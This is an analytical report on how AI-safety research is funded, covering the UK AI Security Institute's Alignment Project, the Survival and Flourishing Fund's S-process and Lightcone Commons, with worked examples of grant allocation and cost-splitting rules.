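The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced over £15 million for the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025, with nine partners. Six more partners joined in February 2026 and brought another £12 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Neither announcement lists how much each of the other five contributed to the remaining £6.4 million.

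| Kind of backer | Names | Known contribution |
|---|---|---|
| British public bodies | AI Security Institute, UK Research and Innovation, Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | The Institute gives grants and its researchers' time; the other two have not stated sums |
| Foreign public bodies and their partners | Canadian AI Safety Institute, Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), Australia's AI Safety Institute | Up to $1M from Canada, for Canadian research; Australia's sum is unstated |
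| Technology companies | OpenAI, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Microsoft | £5.6M from OpenAI; up to £5M in computing credits from AWS; computing from Anthropic; unstated from Microsoft |
| Philanthropic organisations | Schmidt Sciences, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Halcyon Futures, Renaissance Philanthropy | Sums unstated; Renaissance helps to administer OpenAI's grant |
| Investment funds | Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures | Sums unstated; probably venture capital |

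Anthropic's contribution of computing comes from Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The government's own launch announcement credits only AWS with computing.

An organisation listed as a backer may not have paid into the fund. At the launch, ARIA spoke of opportunities to partner on mathematical assurances for AI, which would complement a programme it already runs. The head of one of UK Research and Innovation's councils spoke of coordinating their efforts. Partnering and coordinating can help funders avoid paying for the same work twice, but neither requires them to transfer money.

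The venture capital is for companies, which give investors a share of ownership in return. Universities and non-profits receive grants instead. The forum post *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project* identifies the Safe AI Fund as the investment vehicle of a former president of Y Combinator, the American start-up investor. No backer has published how much it has invested through the project.

### How far the backers merge their money

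The Alignment Project is a joint call in the terms used earlier, though the Institute calls it a global fund. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) states that each grant contract is between "the funder(s)" and the organisation that employs the researcher. The Institute's *How to apply* explains that the Department's contract is standard and not negotiable, and that other funders may issue different terms. Each funder may also review and score applications by its own criteria. The call may include a common fund, since OpenAI and perhaps others let the Institute spend their money.

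Funders can keep their money separate within the joint call, as Canada does. *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) described Canada's contribution of up to $1 million as specifically for Canadian research. In February 2026 CIFAR, the research organisation that handles the money, chose four projects at Canadian universities. Each gets $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026). CIFAR counts them among the sixteen projects of its own safety programme. The first year costs $660,000, so if the $1 million limit still holds, the remainder would pay for a second year of only two of the four.

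Restricting money to one country can be harmless. If all four Canadian projects would have won grants anyway, Canada's payment frees the other backers' money for the next four projects in the ranking, wherever they are. The restriction does harm only if a Canadian project displaces a better one from elsewhere and Canada would have given the same money without the condition. The Alignment Project has not published its ranking, so outsiders cannot tell whether any Canadian project displaced a better one.

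Separate terms benefit researchers. The Institute recommends 4 to 6 months for projects it funds directly, but 6 to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general, so longer projects depend on partners with more flexible money. Four months is barely enough time to hire someone, let alone prove a difficult theorem. The partners also widen the range of eligible organisations. British subsidy law can exclude a company that has received more than £315,000 in certain grants over three years, and only some backers accept companies at all.

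This flexibility leaves applicants uncertain about their freedom to publish, which may depend on which backer pays. The UK AI Security Institute advised them to check before releasing results. Under the Institute's own standard terms, set out in *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, it pays all eligible costs in pounds to the researcher's employer. It normally pays monthly in arrears, after the researcher has reported progress. A university can easily wait a month for its money, but a three-person non-profit may have to borrow to pay salaries. A non-profit outside Britain also bears the risk that the pound will fall.

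It is less clear whether the £27 million includes the computing credits. In 2025 the Institute told applicants that £15 million was available for research proposals, and Davidson listed the AWS credits on top of that sum, so the original figure probably excluded them. The later figure includes whatever Microsoft gave, and Microsoft also sells cloud computing, so some of the new £12 million could be credits. Credits would limit what the fund can support, because they cannot pay salaries and a mathematician working on proofs may have little use for them.

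### Does OpenAI's money influence the choice?

OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant funds more of the good projects the Institute had already vetted, and does not create a new selection process or influence the existing one. Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer the grant, though OpenAI does not explain how.

The dates support OpenAI's account. Shortlisted applicants had to submit their full proposals by 15 October 2025 and expected decisions in November. OpenAI announced its grant in February 2026, long after the Institute had chosen the research priorities. Applicants could not have shaped their proposals to please OpenAI, because it was not yet a backer.

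The rules would have let OpenAI do more, however, because any backer may score applications by its own criteria and write its own contract. OpenAI chose not to, and it or another company could choose differently in a later round. OpenAI also does not explain how the Institute matched its money to projects. If the money went into the Institute's general grant budget, OpenAI had no say in which projects it funded. If OpenAI picked from the list of vetted projects, it could have left an awkward one for someone else to fund without changing the selection process.

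Outsiders can also influence a programme less directly, and some ways of doing so existed before OpenAI gave any money. Seven outside experts guide the project's research focus, according to the UK AI Security Institute. One is Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, whom Transformer identifies as a member of OpenAI's board. Another is Yoshua Bengio, the founder of LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the grants. The Institute's rules require reviewers to consider conflicts of interest, and they state no role for the advisers in choosing grantees. But the rules do not name the members of the Selection Board, which makes the final decisions, so outsiders cannot check for conflicts there. Publishing those names and the funder of each grant would settle most of these doubts.

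OpenAI's late arrival was also useful. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 winners, the average grant was £450,000. OpenAI's share would cover about 12 grants of that size, and the original £15 million about 33. A backer that joins after the reviews can see which good projects the others cannot afford, and spends almost nothing on finding them. It also has less reason to fear the giver's dilemma, because the earlier backers have already committed their money.

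This only works if someone else goes first and pays for the reviews. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its £5.6 million was new money for the field or would have gone to similar researchers anyway.

### From 800 applications to 60 grants

The Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The funded projects are in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

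| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| First applications | Over 800 | |
| Shortlisted for a full application | 101 | About 13% |
| Funded | 60 | 59% |

The Alignment Project's overall success rate was about 7.5%, which was not unusual. The AI Safety Fund's second round funded about 11% of proposals, and the grantmaking.ai round of 2026 funded just under 6%. The Alignment Project's initial application was easier, though, because the form in the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* limits applicants to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the planned results and 200 on the budget.

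If this first form took eight hours and a full proposal took 40, the 800 first applications would have taken 6,400 hours and the 101 full proposals about 4,000, for a total of about 10,400. Asking everyone for a full proposal at the start would have taken 32,000 hours. The two stages would have saved applicants about two-thirds of that time, although applicants would still have spent a combined 174 hours for each project funded.

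Institute researchers, called research sponsors, assessed the first applications for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use, and the team's ability to deliver. A sponsor then spent up to four weeks helping each shortlisted team improve its methods, plan and budget. Sponsors could not take part in the final assessment because the Institute worried they would argue for the proposals they had helped write. A separate panel of reviewers recommended projects to the Selection Board, which made the final decision.

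Few foundations could offer this much help, which requires a lot of staff. The timetable allowed a week between the deadline, 10 September, and the results of the first stage. If each application had two readers who spent 15 minutes each, the work would have taken ten people a full working week. The Institute announced the winners about 23 weeks after the deadline. It had hoped to tell applicants the outcome within ten weeks, and it has not said whether it did so and kept the list private until the government's summit announcement. Even so, 23 weeks is half the time the AI Safety Fund took to name its second group of grantees.

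The average grant is less certain than the success rate. In February the UK AI Security Institute described the £27 million as the total funding available. On its later web page, *The Alignment Project*, it reported awarding more than £27 million to over 60 projects in the first round. If £5 million of that was computing credits, the average cash grant was about £367,000 rather than £450,000. The Canadian grants are much smaller, at roughly £90,000 for the first year.

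### Economists, physicists and a machine that checks itself

The grantees work in mathematics, economics, cognitive science and learning theory (the mathematical study of how machines learn from data), among other fields. The forum post quoted earlier calls the research agenda surprisingly theoretical. This was deliberate, because the Institute wanted people who had never worked on AI safety, and it invited applications from researchers only beginning to explore the subject.

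LawZero is building a system it calls Scientist AI. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and they exchange their reasoning in ordinary language so that people can inspect it. LawZero trains the checking part to have as little agency as possible, meaning that it should judge claims without pursuing goals. Another component tracks where each piece of web data came from and how far to trust it, so that the model can distinguish fact from opinion. Governments have also funded LawZero's work directly.

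The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT study mechanism design, the theory of how to write rules that lead people with their own interests to a good result. They and their colleagues are applying it to AI systems, which differ from people in ways that matter to the theory. For example, a developer can build an AI system that forgets a confidential figure after using it, which an employer cannot make a worker do. The project examines what a system should remember and how its behaviour adapts to users' preferences over time.

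At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model during training. Many different settings of a large model can fit the training data equally well, and it is hard to predict which one present optimisers will reach. Their method draws on physics and follows a known probability distribution. The team will test it on larger models and examine whether researchers can use it to steer training towards safer solutions.

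One of the Canadian projects, led by Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta, concerns failures too rare for ordinary tests to catch reliably. If a model does something dangerous once in a million requests, a tester who tries a million independent requests has a 37% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and needs about three million to have a 95% chance of catching it. Jiang plans to adapt statistical methods that other fields use to estimate the risk of rare events without waiting for them to happen.

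These choices make sense as a way to cover a wider range of research. OpenAI argues that companies are best placed to do research that needs their newest models and large amounts of computing, while outsiders should explore ideas that would still matter if today's methods stopped working. A company that already employs many people to run experiments gains little from funding a few more elsewhere. A team of economists is also less likely to fail for the same reason as an AI company's engineers. The danger is that newcomers' theory is never applied to a real system. The practical-use criterion and the sponsors' regular calls with grantees were meant to reduce that danger, and both depend on the Institute having people who understand the work.

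### The second round that did not open

In February 2026 the Department promised a second round that summer, and in March the project still expected to reopen then, according to its website. By August, according to the same website, the Institute was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other grants to academics.

The Institute gave no reason, but many of the people who ran the first round had left. In June Geoffrey Irving, the Institute's chief scientist, and members of its alignment team announced a new non-profit, Resolution, which said the team had run the Alignment Project. Losing several of the specialists who could read proposals and sponsor teams was probably a bigger problem than losing Irving. Irving's departure alone might not have stopped a second round, since alignment had come to take up only about a fifth of the chief scientist's work as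 a technical adviser, as Irving recalls in *Reflections on AISI*.

A lack of money may have been another reason. If the first round spent all £27 million, as the website now indicates, a second one needed new contributions as well as new staff. Backers also had less reason to pay for a round that nobody was available to run. Neither Resolution nor the Institute has connected the departures to the decision.

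The existing grants do not replace the lost round. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* page described two other programmes. The Challenge Fund pays up to £200,000 for a project on AI safety or security, a fifth of the Alignment Project's usual maximum. The other programme, on risks to society's wider systems, had closed to applications.

Unlike the AI Safety Fund's donors, most of the Alignment Project's backers still hold their own money and can spend it as they like. They lost the application system, the reviewers and the sponsors, none of which they had built themselves. OpenAI had cited these arrangements as a reason for joining, praising the Institute's experience and a grantmaking process already under way.

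Applicants lost more than the backers did. The Institute had told unsuccessful teams they could revise their proposals and reapply. Forty-one shortlisted teams had already written full proposals with an Institute researcher's help. At the average grant size, funding all of them would have cost about £18 million. Some surely did not deserve funding, but a foundation entering the field could save months by starting with that list and the reviewers' comments, if the teams agreed to share them.

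The departures may also affect the winners. A two-year project that began in spring 2026 will run until 2028, and its sponsor may now work elsewhere. The Institute can assign another sponsor, but the replacement may not know the subject as well, so staff changes disrupt promised expert help much more than cash grants.

The backers could protect a future round by hiring an administrator that does not depend on the same few scientists. Experts from several institutions could judge the proposals, with each reading a small share. This would cost more than borrowing the Institute's staff, and the backers would lose some of the Institute's advantages, including its knowledge of the newest models and its close contact with the officials who might use the results.

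Irving and the other founders of Resolution raised money quickly. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project. Part of the grant depends on hiring and computing needs.

### The same design without a government in charge

Schmidt Sciences and ARIA, two of the Alignment Project's backers, also support the June 2026 call on multi-agent safety, described earlier. It concerns groups of AI agents that may cause harm even if each behaves well alone.

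| | Alignment Project | Multi-agent call |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | UK AI Security Institute | Schmidt Sciences |
| Size | Over £27M (about $36M) | Up to $10M |
| Who pays for a project | One or more backers, on their own terms | One or more backers, on their own terms |
| Overheads | 20% of labour costs, or a calculated figure, under the Institute's rules | At most 10% of the award, if Schmidt Sciences pays |
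| Awards | 60, announced in February 2026 | None announced by 1 November 2026 |

On a project with £200,000 of labour and £50,000 of other direct costs, the Institute's simplest option adds £40,000 for overheads, meaning the employer's offices and administration. Schmidt Sciences' limit allows at most about £28,000. A university that normally charges more than either would have to cover the difference itself or tell its researcher not to apply.

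The two calls can also attract similar research. Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto, one of the Canadian grantees, is using game theory to look for guarantees about groups of AI agents, which is close to the subject of the 2026 call. Schmidt Sciences and ARIA take part in both calls, so they don't have to rely on applicants to tell them about such overlap. They are well placed to notice if a new proposal repeats Jin's work, or to fund one that builds on it.

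If the multi-agent call takes as long as the Alignment Project did, the funders will name the winners in mid-January 2027. The lack of awards by November was therefore not yet a sign of trouble.

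## The S-process and Lightcone Commons: shared evaluation, separate money

The Alignment Project's backers controlled their own money but depended on one institute's staff to choose well. Funders in the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also share evaluators, but SFF invites a new group of them for each grant round. These part-time evaluators are called recommenders, and software turns their separate opinions into a list of grants. The funders keep their money until the list is final. SFF calls this method the S-process. By its own count, SFF has organised about $216 million in gifts and grants since it began in 2019.

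SFF's rounds in 2021 had two and three funders. By 2024 only Jaan Tallinn was left, and SFF had more than one funder again when Dustin Moskovitz joined in 2026. Manifund incorrectly describes the main round of 2026 as the first that SFF ran for more than one funder.

### From opinions to grants

A round begins with the choice of recommenders. In 2021 Tallinn looked for people with varied outlooks, both new and returning, and made the selection partly random. Recommenders declare their conflicts of interest at the start. Anyone with a conflict can answer questions about the applicant but must stay out of the discussion and cannot fund that applicant.

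Each recommender then gives every project a marginal value curve, which shows how much good each further dollar would do. The recommender sets the value of the first dollar, the amount at which another dollar would do no good, and how much the curve bends in between. The default is a straight line, so if a project could use up to $1 million, the dollar after $500,000 counts for half as much as the first. In 2021 the recommenders could also put money into an imaginary organisation called "hold", which meant returning it to the funders for a later round.

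The recommenders meet several times, mostly to discuss projects they disagree about, and can change their curves until the end of the last meeting. The funders also draw curves, which show how much they want to give through each recommender. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says the funders can also adjust the final list. In the second round of 2021, the recommender with the most money to direct had about twice as much as the one with the least.

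The software then goes through the recommenders in turn. Each time, it takes $1,000 from one recommender's share and gives it to the project that person's curves rate highest, after counting what everyone has given so far.

Suppose recommenders A and B have four turns each, and A goes first. In their curves, *x*, *y* and *z* are the thousands of dollars that projects X, Y and Z have already received from A and B combined. The curves never fall below zero.

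| | Project X | Project Y | Project Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's curve | 10 − *x* | 6 − *y* | 0 |
| B's curve | 4 − *x* | 10 − 2*y* | 5 − *z* |

The eight turns go as follows.

| Turn | Recommender | Value of the next $1,000 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | X 10, Y 6 | X |
| 2 | B | X 3, Y 10, Z 5 | Y |
| 3 | A | X 9, Y 5 | X |
| 4 | B | X 2, Y 8, Z 5 | Y |
| 5 | A | X 8, Y 4 | X |
| 6 | B | X 1, Y 6, Z 5 | Y |
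| 7 | A | X 7, Y 3 | X |
| 8 | B | X 0, Y 4, Z 5 | Z |

X gets $4,000, Y gets $3,000 and Z gets $1,000. If the software instead averaged the two curves and assigned each $1,000 to the project with the highest average, Y would start at 8, X at 7 and Z at only 2.5, because A sees no value in Z. X and Y would get $4,000 each and Z would get nothing.

Compared with taking turns, averaging moves $1,000 from Z to Y, which A counts as a gain of 3 and B as a loss of 1. If A and B measure value in the same units, the averaged list is better by 2, but nobody knows whether they do. Averaging also gives more influence to whoever writes bigger numbers. If B doubled every value, the averaged list would become $3,000 for X, $4,000 for Y and $1,000 for Z, so B could get Z funded by exaggerating. Doubling has no effect when recommenders take turns, because B's favourite project on each turn stays the same.

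The best projects may be hundreds of times as valuable as the worst ones that still deserve money, but in 2021 no recommender entered numbers that far apart. Their curves worked mainly as rankings, which are all that turn-taking requires.

### One enthusiast is enough

Under this system, a project needs only one recommender who rates it above the alternatives, not a majority. That suits research, where a good idea may look odd to most people. The recommenders also found more uses for money as a group. In 2021 they spent nearly all of the $9.6 million, which none of them would have done alone.

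Since 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has taken the idea further by dividing its recommenders into tracks. The Freedom Track looks for ways to avoid concentrations of authority, and the Fairness Track looks for ways to use AI to help people with little power. According to SFF's *S-Process Tracks*, the fund wanted people who strongly hold one of these values to judge proposals that promote it. A single mixed committee might find such proposals too one-sided.

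The same rule lets one enthusiast fund a harmful project. Suppose A thinks Z is dangerous and that each $1,000 given to it does harm worth 20. Z still gets its $1,000 on the last turn, because the lowest value A can enter is zero, the same value A would enter for a project that is merely dull. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. If any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides, and may have misjudged the risk.

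Recommenders can still try to talk each other out of a grant, and in 2021 this stopped several. At first, any recommender could also object to a grant and have SFF leave it off its public list, though the money would still go out. The recommenders unanimously gave up this right, partly because anyone who did not use it would seem to endorse every grant on the list.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who served as a recommender that year, suggested letting recommenders enter negative numbers that the others could see. He also suggested first funding any project that most recommenders would fund if they controlled all the money, which would leave the turns for projects they disagreed about. But both changes would give recommenders new ways to act strategically. For example, if negative numbers reduced a project's grant, a recommender could use them against a project only because it competed with one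 they preferred.

### Faster money, matched money and leftover projects

A round takes six to eight months, which is too long for many new projects, so SFF also makes speculation grants. About 40 speculators each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 and can approve a grant alone. Most organisations receive the money within a month of approval. In April and May 2026, speculators approved over $8 million.

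These grants are also the usual way into the main round. An applicant with a speculation grant is guaranteed consideration, and over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Recommenders can add applications without one but rarely do, so an applicant usually needs support from a speculator and then from a recommender. Speculators get money back in their budgets when a later round settles their grants, which gives them some reason to guess what future recommenders will like instead of trusting their own judgement.

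In 2025 SFF added matching pledges, in which its funders promise to add to outside donations at a set rate. Suppose they pledge two dollars for every outside dollar, up to $200,000. If outsiders give $100,000, the project receives $300,000. If they give only $40,000, the funders pay $80,000 and keep the other $120,000. In Varian's theory, this kind of subsidy can raise total giving. It works only if the funders would really keep the unmatched money and recommenders can judge how much outsiders would have given anyway.

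The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists grants beyond the roughly $35 million that Tallinn expected to give that year. SFF found them by simulating the round with a larger budget. Other donors can use the list to see which projects Tallinn had not fully funded, without paying for any evaluation. Funders caught in the giver's dilemma have reason to hide this information. The list goes out of date as donors act on it, so it is most useful soon after a round.

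### Twice the expected money in 2026

SFF announced the results of its 2026 main round on 30 September. After later revisions, it recommended 115 grants totaling $63.13 million, with Tallinn paying $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million.

| Who made the recommendations | Estimate before the round | Amount recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track, 6 recommenders | $10–20M | $13.49M |
| Freedom Track, 3 recommenders | $2–4M | $31.22M |
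| Fairness Track, 3 recommenders | $2–4M | $8.02M |
| "Synthetic Mean Recommender" | none | $10.40M |
| **Total** | **$14–28M** | **$63.13M** |

Three people in the Freedom Track directed almost half the money, about eight times the most that SFF had planned for them. That money did not necessarily go to projects about freedom, because recommenders in every track could evaluate every application. The result does show how much power the funders keep. In most common funds a board sets each programme's budget in advance, but Tallinn and Moskovitz could read the recommendations before deciding whom to back. Judging by its name, the synthetic recommender is a computed average of the human ones. If so, SFF now gives about a sixth of its money in a way that favours broad agreement.

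Moskovitz's money seems to have added to SFF's giving rather than replaced Tallinn's. Tallinn was the only funder in 2025, when SFF recommended $34.33 million, and he gave almost the same amount in 2026. It is harder to tell whether Moskovitz gave less elsewhere, but Coefficient Giving, which also spends his money, planned to give far more in 2026.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) estimates of how much each round will distribute are only a rough guide for applicants. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists the totals for eleven rounds from 2019 to 2024. Eight exceeded the top of the estimate, sometimes only slightly, and none fell below the bottom. Funders who keep their own money can give more when they like the proposals, which a common fund with a fixed balance can't do, but applicants can't predict their grants well enough to plan around them.

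### The dispute over the 2026 round

Applicants waited 23 weeks from the 22 April deadline to the announcement, about as long as the Alignment Project's applicants had. The S-process was supposed to avoid the long waits of slower institutions, since its funders do not need to agree on anything.

In *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), one of the six Main Track recommenders blamed much of SFF's trouble on workload and bad software. SFF had told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work, including one hour to glance at 150 to 200 applications and rate their interest in each, or 18 to 24 seconds per application. The applications were so long that this recommender read none in full, and many recommenders relied on AI summaries.

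The recommender also doubted that the curves matched what people believed. One experienced colleague had entered curves under which no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and changed some of them when challenged. A commenter who may have been that colleague thought the figures made more sense in context, but endorsed the criticism overall. The settings for matching pledges were even less reliable, because SFF explained the details only at the end and several recommenders probably kept the defaults.

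Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs the process, disputed parts of this. It replied that proposals had risen from about 120 to about 200, that recommenders only had to form opinions on 50, and that they did divide the work among themselves. It accepted that its software was not consistently good enough. If each of the twelve recommenders had spent 30 hours, they would have directed about $175,000 per hour of work. Even if they spent three times as long, that's very little checking for so much money. The critic still thought the grants probably achieved over half of what a better system could have with the same budget.

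A more serious dispute was over who made the final decision on grants. SFC can refuse to handle a grant if it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. In 2026 it asked nine outside organisations to give a positive opinion, give a negative one or abstain on each of 30 to 35 proposed grants. It initially told recommenders and speculators that this panel could approve or veto grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) calls this a miscommunication, for which SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility, and says the opinions were never binding. Ashkie also acknowledged confusion, delays and a backlash from evaluators, and confirmed that SFC had not handled some applications that evaluators wanted to fund.

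SFC explained that it did not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to support work that would predictably inflame public debate about AI. These concerns are reasonable, and the S-process has no other protection against a recommender who backs something harmful, but the panel is a poor safeguard. SFC chose organisations it had worked with or recommended for funding, and especially wanted those active in the same area as the proposed grant. Some may therefore compete with the applicants they judge. Only four have agreed to be named, and SFC tells recommenders the count of opinions but not who gave them, so an applicant cannot find out whether a rival argued against its grant.

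If SFC refuses a project, the funders still have their money and can pay the project directly. They can also withdraw funding after a recommendation. On 3 October, SFF cancelled its recommendation for one researcher over public statements it found objectionable, and the funders kept whatever they had not already paid.

### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka, whose team had helped develop SFF's software, launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026. It keeps the basic idea of the S-process but is open to any funder who can be trusted with confidential applications and might give at least $50,000. Funders see all the applications and nearly all the evaluations before they promise anything, and can leave at any time before the round ends.

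Evaluators on Lightcone Commons write a funding order, which lists the projects they would pay for and how much each should get before the next one becomes a better use of money. Funders write orders too, and can list evaluators as well as projects. A funder might give through one evaluator until her next recommendation is no better than a second evaluator's, and then through both. Habryka estimates that a round takes two or three hours for a funder who brings a trusted evaluator, about ten for one who has to choose among unfamiliar evaluators, and about 50 for one who wants to pick projects without evaluators' help.

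When several funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. For example, if one funder has $30 million and wants a project to have up to $100,000, and another has $10 million and wants it to have up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 three to one. The larger funder pays $75,000 of that and the smaller pays $25,000. The smaller funder then pays the last $50,000 alone, so each pays $75,000 in total.

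When one funder gives more, the rule can also free up money for the other's favourite projects. Suppose the same two funders agree on $20 million of projects and spend everything else on favourites that the other does not want. The larger pays $15 million of the shared bill and has $15 million left, while the smaller pays $5 million and has $5 million left. If the smaller funder raises its budget to $30 million, they split the shared bill equally, and each has $20 million for its favourites. A quarter of the additional $20 million has in effect gone to projects that only the other funder wanted. This is a mild version of the neutrality result, and a funder who dislikes the other's favourites may give less because of it.

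At the end of a round, whenever one funder changes their list, the others can respond. The round can close only once every funder has approved their own final list. If the changes keep going in circles, Habryka can propose a compromise or remove a funder. Funders have two months to pay after the round closes, and Lightcone bars anyone who doesn't from later rounds.

No funder or evaluator can veto another's grant. Lightcone's charity may refuse to process a payment, but the funder can then send the money directly. This makes it clearer who decides than under SFC's arrangement, but offers less protection if one funder backs something dangerous.

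Lightcone charges 5% on top of the grants, 3% for the platform and 2% for the evaluators. On $45 million of grants the full fee would be $2.25 million, although the largest funders get a discount. The evaluators' share would be up to $900,000, an average of $60,000 for each of the 15 Lightcone had confirmed by November. Paying them should buy more careful work than SFF got from its recommenders' 30 hours. But evaluators earn more when funders give more through them, and they earn nothing for advising a funder to wait for better projects.

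Projects that can't wait for a round can get money from direct grantors, who have budgets from one or more funders and can decide alone. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the project is then awarded $50,000 in the next round, $10,000 of the award goes back into the grantor's budget and the project receives the other $40,000. If the project is awarded nothing, the grantor's budget stays $10,000 smaller, though a funder may choose to make up some of the loss. Grantors can therefore take risks, but they run out of money if the evaluators rarely agree with them.

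### Lightcone's first round

At the launch, Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. Tallinn offered $10 million on condition that others provided another $10 million, which is one way to avoid the giver's dilemma. Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million. The Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund offered about $2 million each. Including offers from two anonymous donors and two smaller ones, the total came to about $24 million.

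As of 1 November, Lightcone expected to grant about $45 million but had not published a final total or a list of grantees. The funders seemed to have decided by then, because Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company, announced that day that it would receive $275,000. Applications had closed on 23 August, so the round took about ten weeks, less than half as long as SFF's. Habryka wants to hold monthly rounds and cut the average wait to two or three weeks.

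It's too early to judge the grants, and the growth in money should be interpreted with some caution. About 60% of the original offers came from Tallinn and Moskovitz, so at that point the platform had mainly given two existing SFF funders another way to give, rather than attracting new funders. The doubling since then may have changed this, but Lightcone no longer publishes most funders' amounts. Funders can also support anything they like, so not all the money is for AI safety.

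Lightcone also helps smaller programmes that don't want to build their own system. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction from people, ran its first round by email and gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants. It planned to use Lightcone for its second round.

### What people gain by playing the system

Mowshowitz has been an SFF recommender four times and is also an evaluator for Lightcone. After the 2021 round, he described how applicants and recommenders could get more than their share, and most of his points apply to both systems.

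Applicants can get larger grants by asking for more than they need. Suppose a recommender values the first dollar to a project at 10 and has enough money to fund anything worth at least 4. If the recommender thinks the project can use $200,000 and draws the value of each additional dollar as a straight line falling to zero at that amount, the line reaches 4 at $120,000, and the grant stops there. If the applicant makes a plausible case for using $400,000, the grant rises to $240,000, even though the recommender still values the first dollar at 10. An applicant who needs $200,000 therefore has a reason to exaggerate, since an accurate request brings in too little, although the exaggerated one brings in too much. Recommenders can bend the curve to correct for this, but Mowshowitz felt that choosing a curve to produce a particular grant was a kind of cheating.

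An organisation that has exaggerated how large a grant it can use may also feel pressure to spend the money and expand so that it can ask for as much again. Splitting the grant between funders does not reduce this pressure, and may make them less careful because each pays only part of any excess.

More competition should help somewhat, because recommenders have a stronger reason to question a padded request when other good projects need the money. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2025) in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, recalls that he had to search for worthy applicants in 2021, but by 2025 he found more good ones than the fund could support.

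Insiders have an advantage mainly because recommenders lack time. Recommenders already know some applicants, or know people who can vouch for them, while a stranger would take hours to investigate. Insiders are also more likely to hear about a round and to know what reviewers want. In 2021 most of the money went to organisations that openly identified with the effective altruism movement, although SFF has no formal connection with it. But being too close to a recommender can hurt an applicant. Mowshowitz had to withdraw from judging Lightcone's parent organisation that year and believes this cost it a good deal of money.

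Lightcone tries to make applying easier for outsiders. Its form has only four required parts, and it imports applications from Manifund, grantmaking.ai and the Long-Term Future Fund. A screening team reads every application, but evaluators can ignore any they like, whereas SFF requires its recommenders to at least skim them all. Habryka personally selects the evaluators, except those whom funders bring. However the funders split the funding, an outsider may get a quicker answer from Lightcone without getting a closer look.

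The bill-splitting rule helps most against strategic waiting. Under the S-process, two recommenders who like the same project each gain if the other ranks it higher, because the other then funds it and they can use their own turns for something else. Mowshowitz thought his colleagues had resisted this temptation, partly out of goodwill and partly because they wanted SFF to invite them back. Lightcone's rule removes the advantage of committing late, because once both funders have revealed what they want, their budgets determine how much each pays, regardless of who went first.

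But funders can still gain by hiding what they want. In the earlier example, if the $30 million funder pretends to have no interest in the project, the $10 million funder pays the full $150,000. The project gets the same amount, and the larger funder saves $75,000. The smaller funder can cut its own offer before the round closes, but only if it suspects the larger one is pretending. By default, all funders can see the evaluators' funding orders, which makes it harder for a funder to hide an interest that its own evaluator has already written down.

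The rule also covers only money that funders bring to the platform. The recommender who criticised SFF thought that colleagues paid too little attention to what Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, was already funding. Good Ventures would often prefer that more flexible funders support good projects it can't fund itself, rather than organisations it already funds. To find those projects, Lightcone's evaluators need to know what Good Ventures, the largest funder in the field, is planning, but most of its grants never pass through a shared system.

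## Coefficient Giving and other funders that give directly

Coefficient Giving makes most of its grants without involving another funder. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of its money, has no staff. Cari Tuna says in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that she and Dustin Moskovitz found no organisation able to advise donors like them, so they helped build one that they always intended other donors to use too.

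### How Coefficient chooses

Most grants begin when a staff member, the grant investigator, notices a promising person or organisation and arranges a conversation. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, if senior colleagues are also interested, the investigator spends one to three months on the case, or four to six if it is complex, and takes up about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Managers then decide, often within two weeks. A separate body, such as Good Ventures or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, does the legal checks and pays. In practice the decision is Coefficient's, since over 99.5% of the grants it has conditionally approved have received funding.

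Coefficient's grant terms are fairly light. It does not ask for written reports by default, and its investigators usually check in with grantees every six months. It caps overheads at 10% of direct costs for universities and usually at 15% for other organisations. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation needs reports on some grants for legal reasons, but Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* advises grantees to spend as little time on them as possible, because Coefficient's staff rarely see them.

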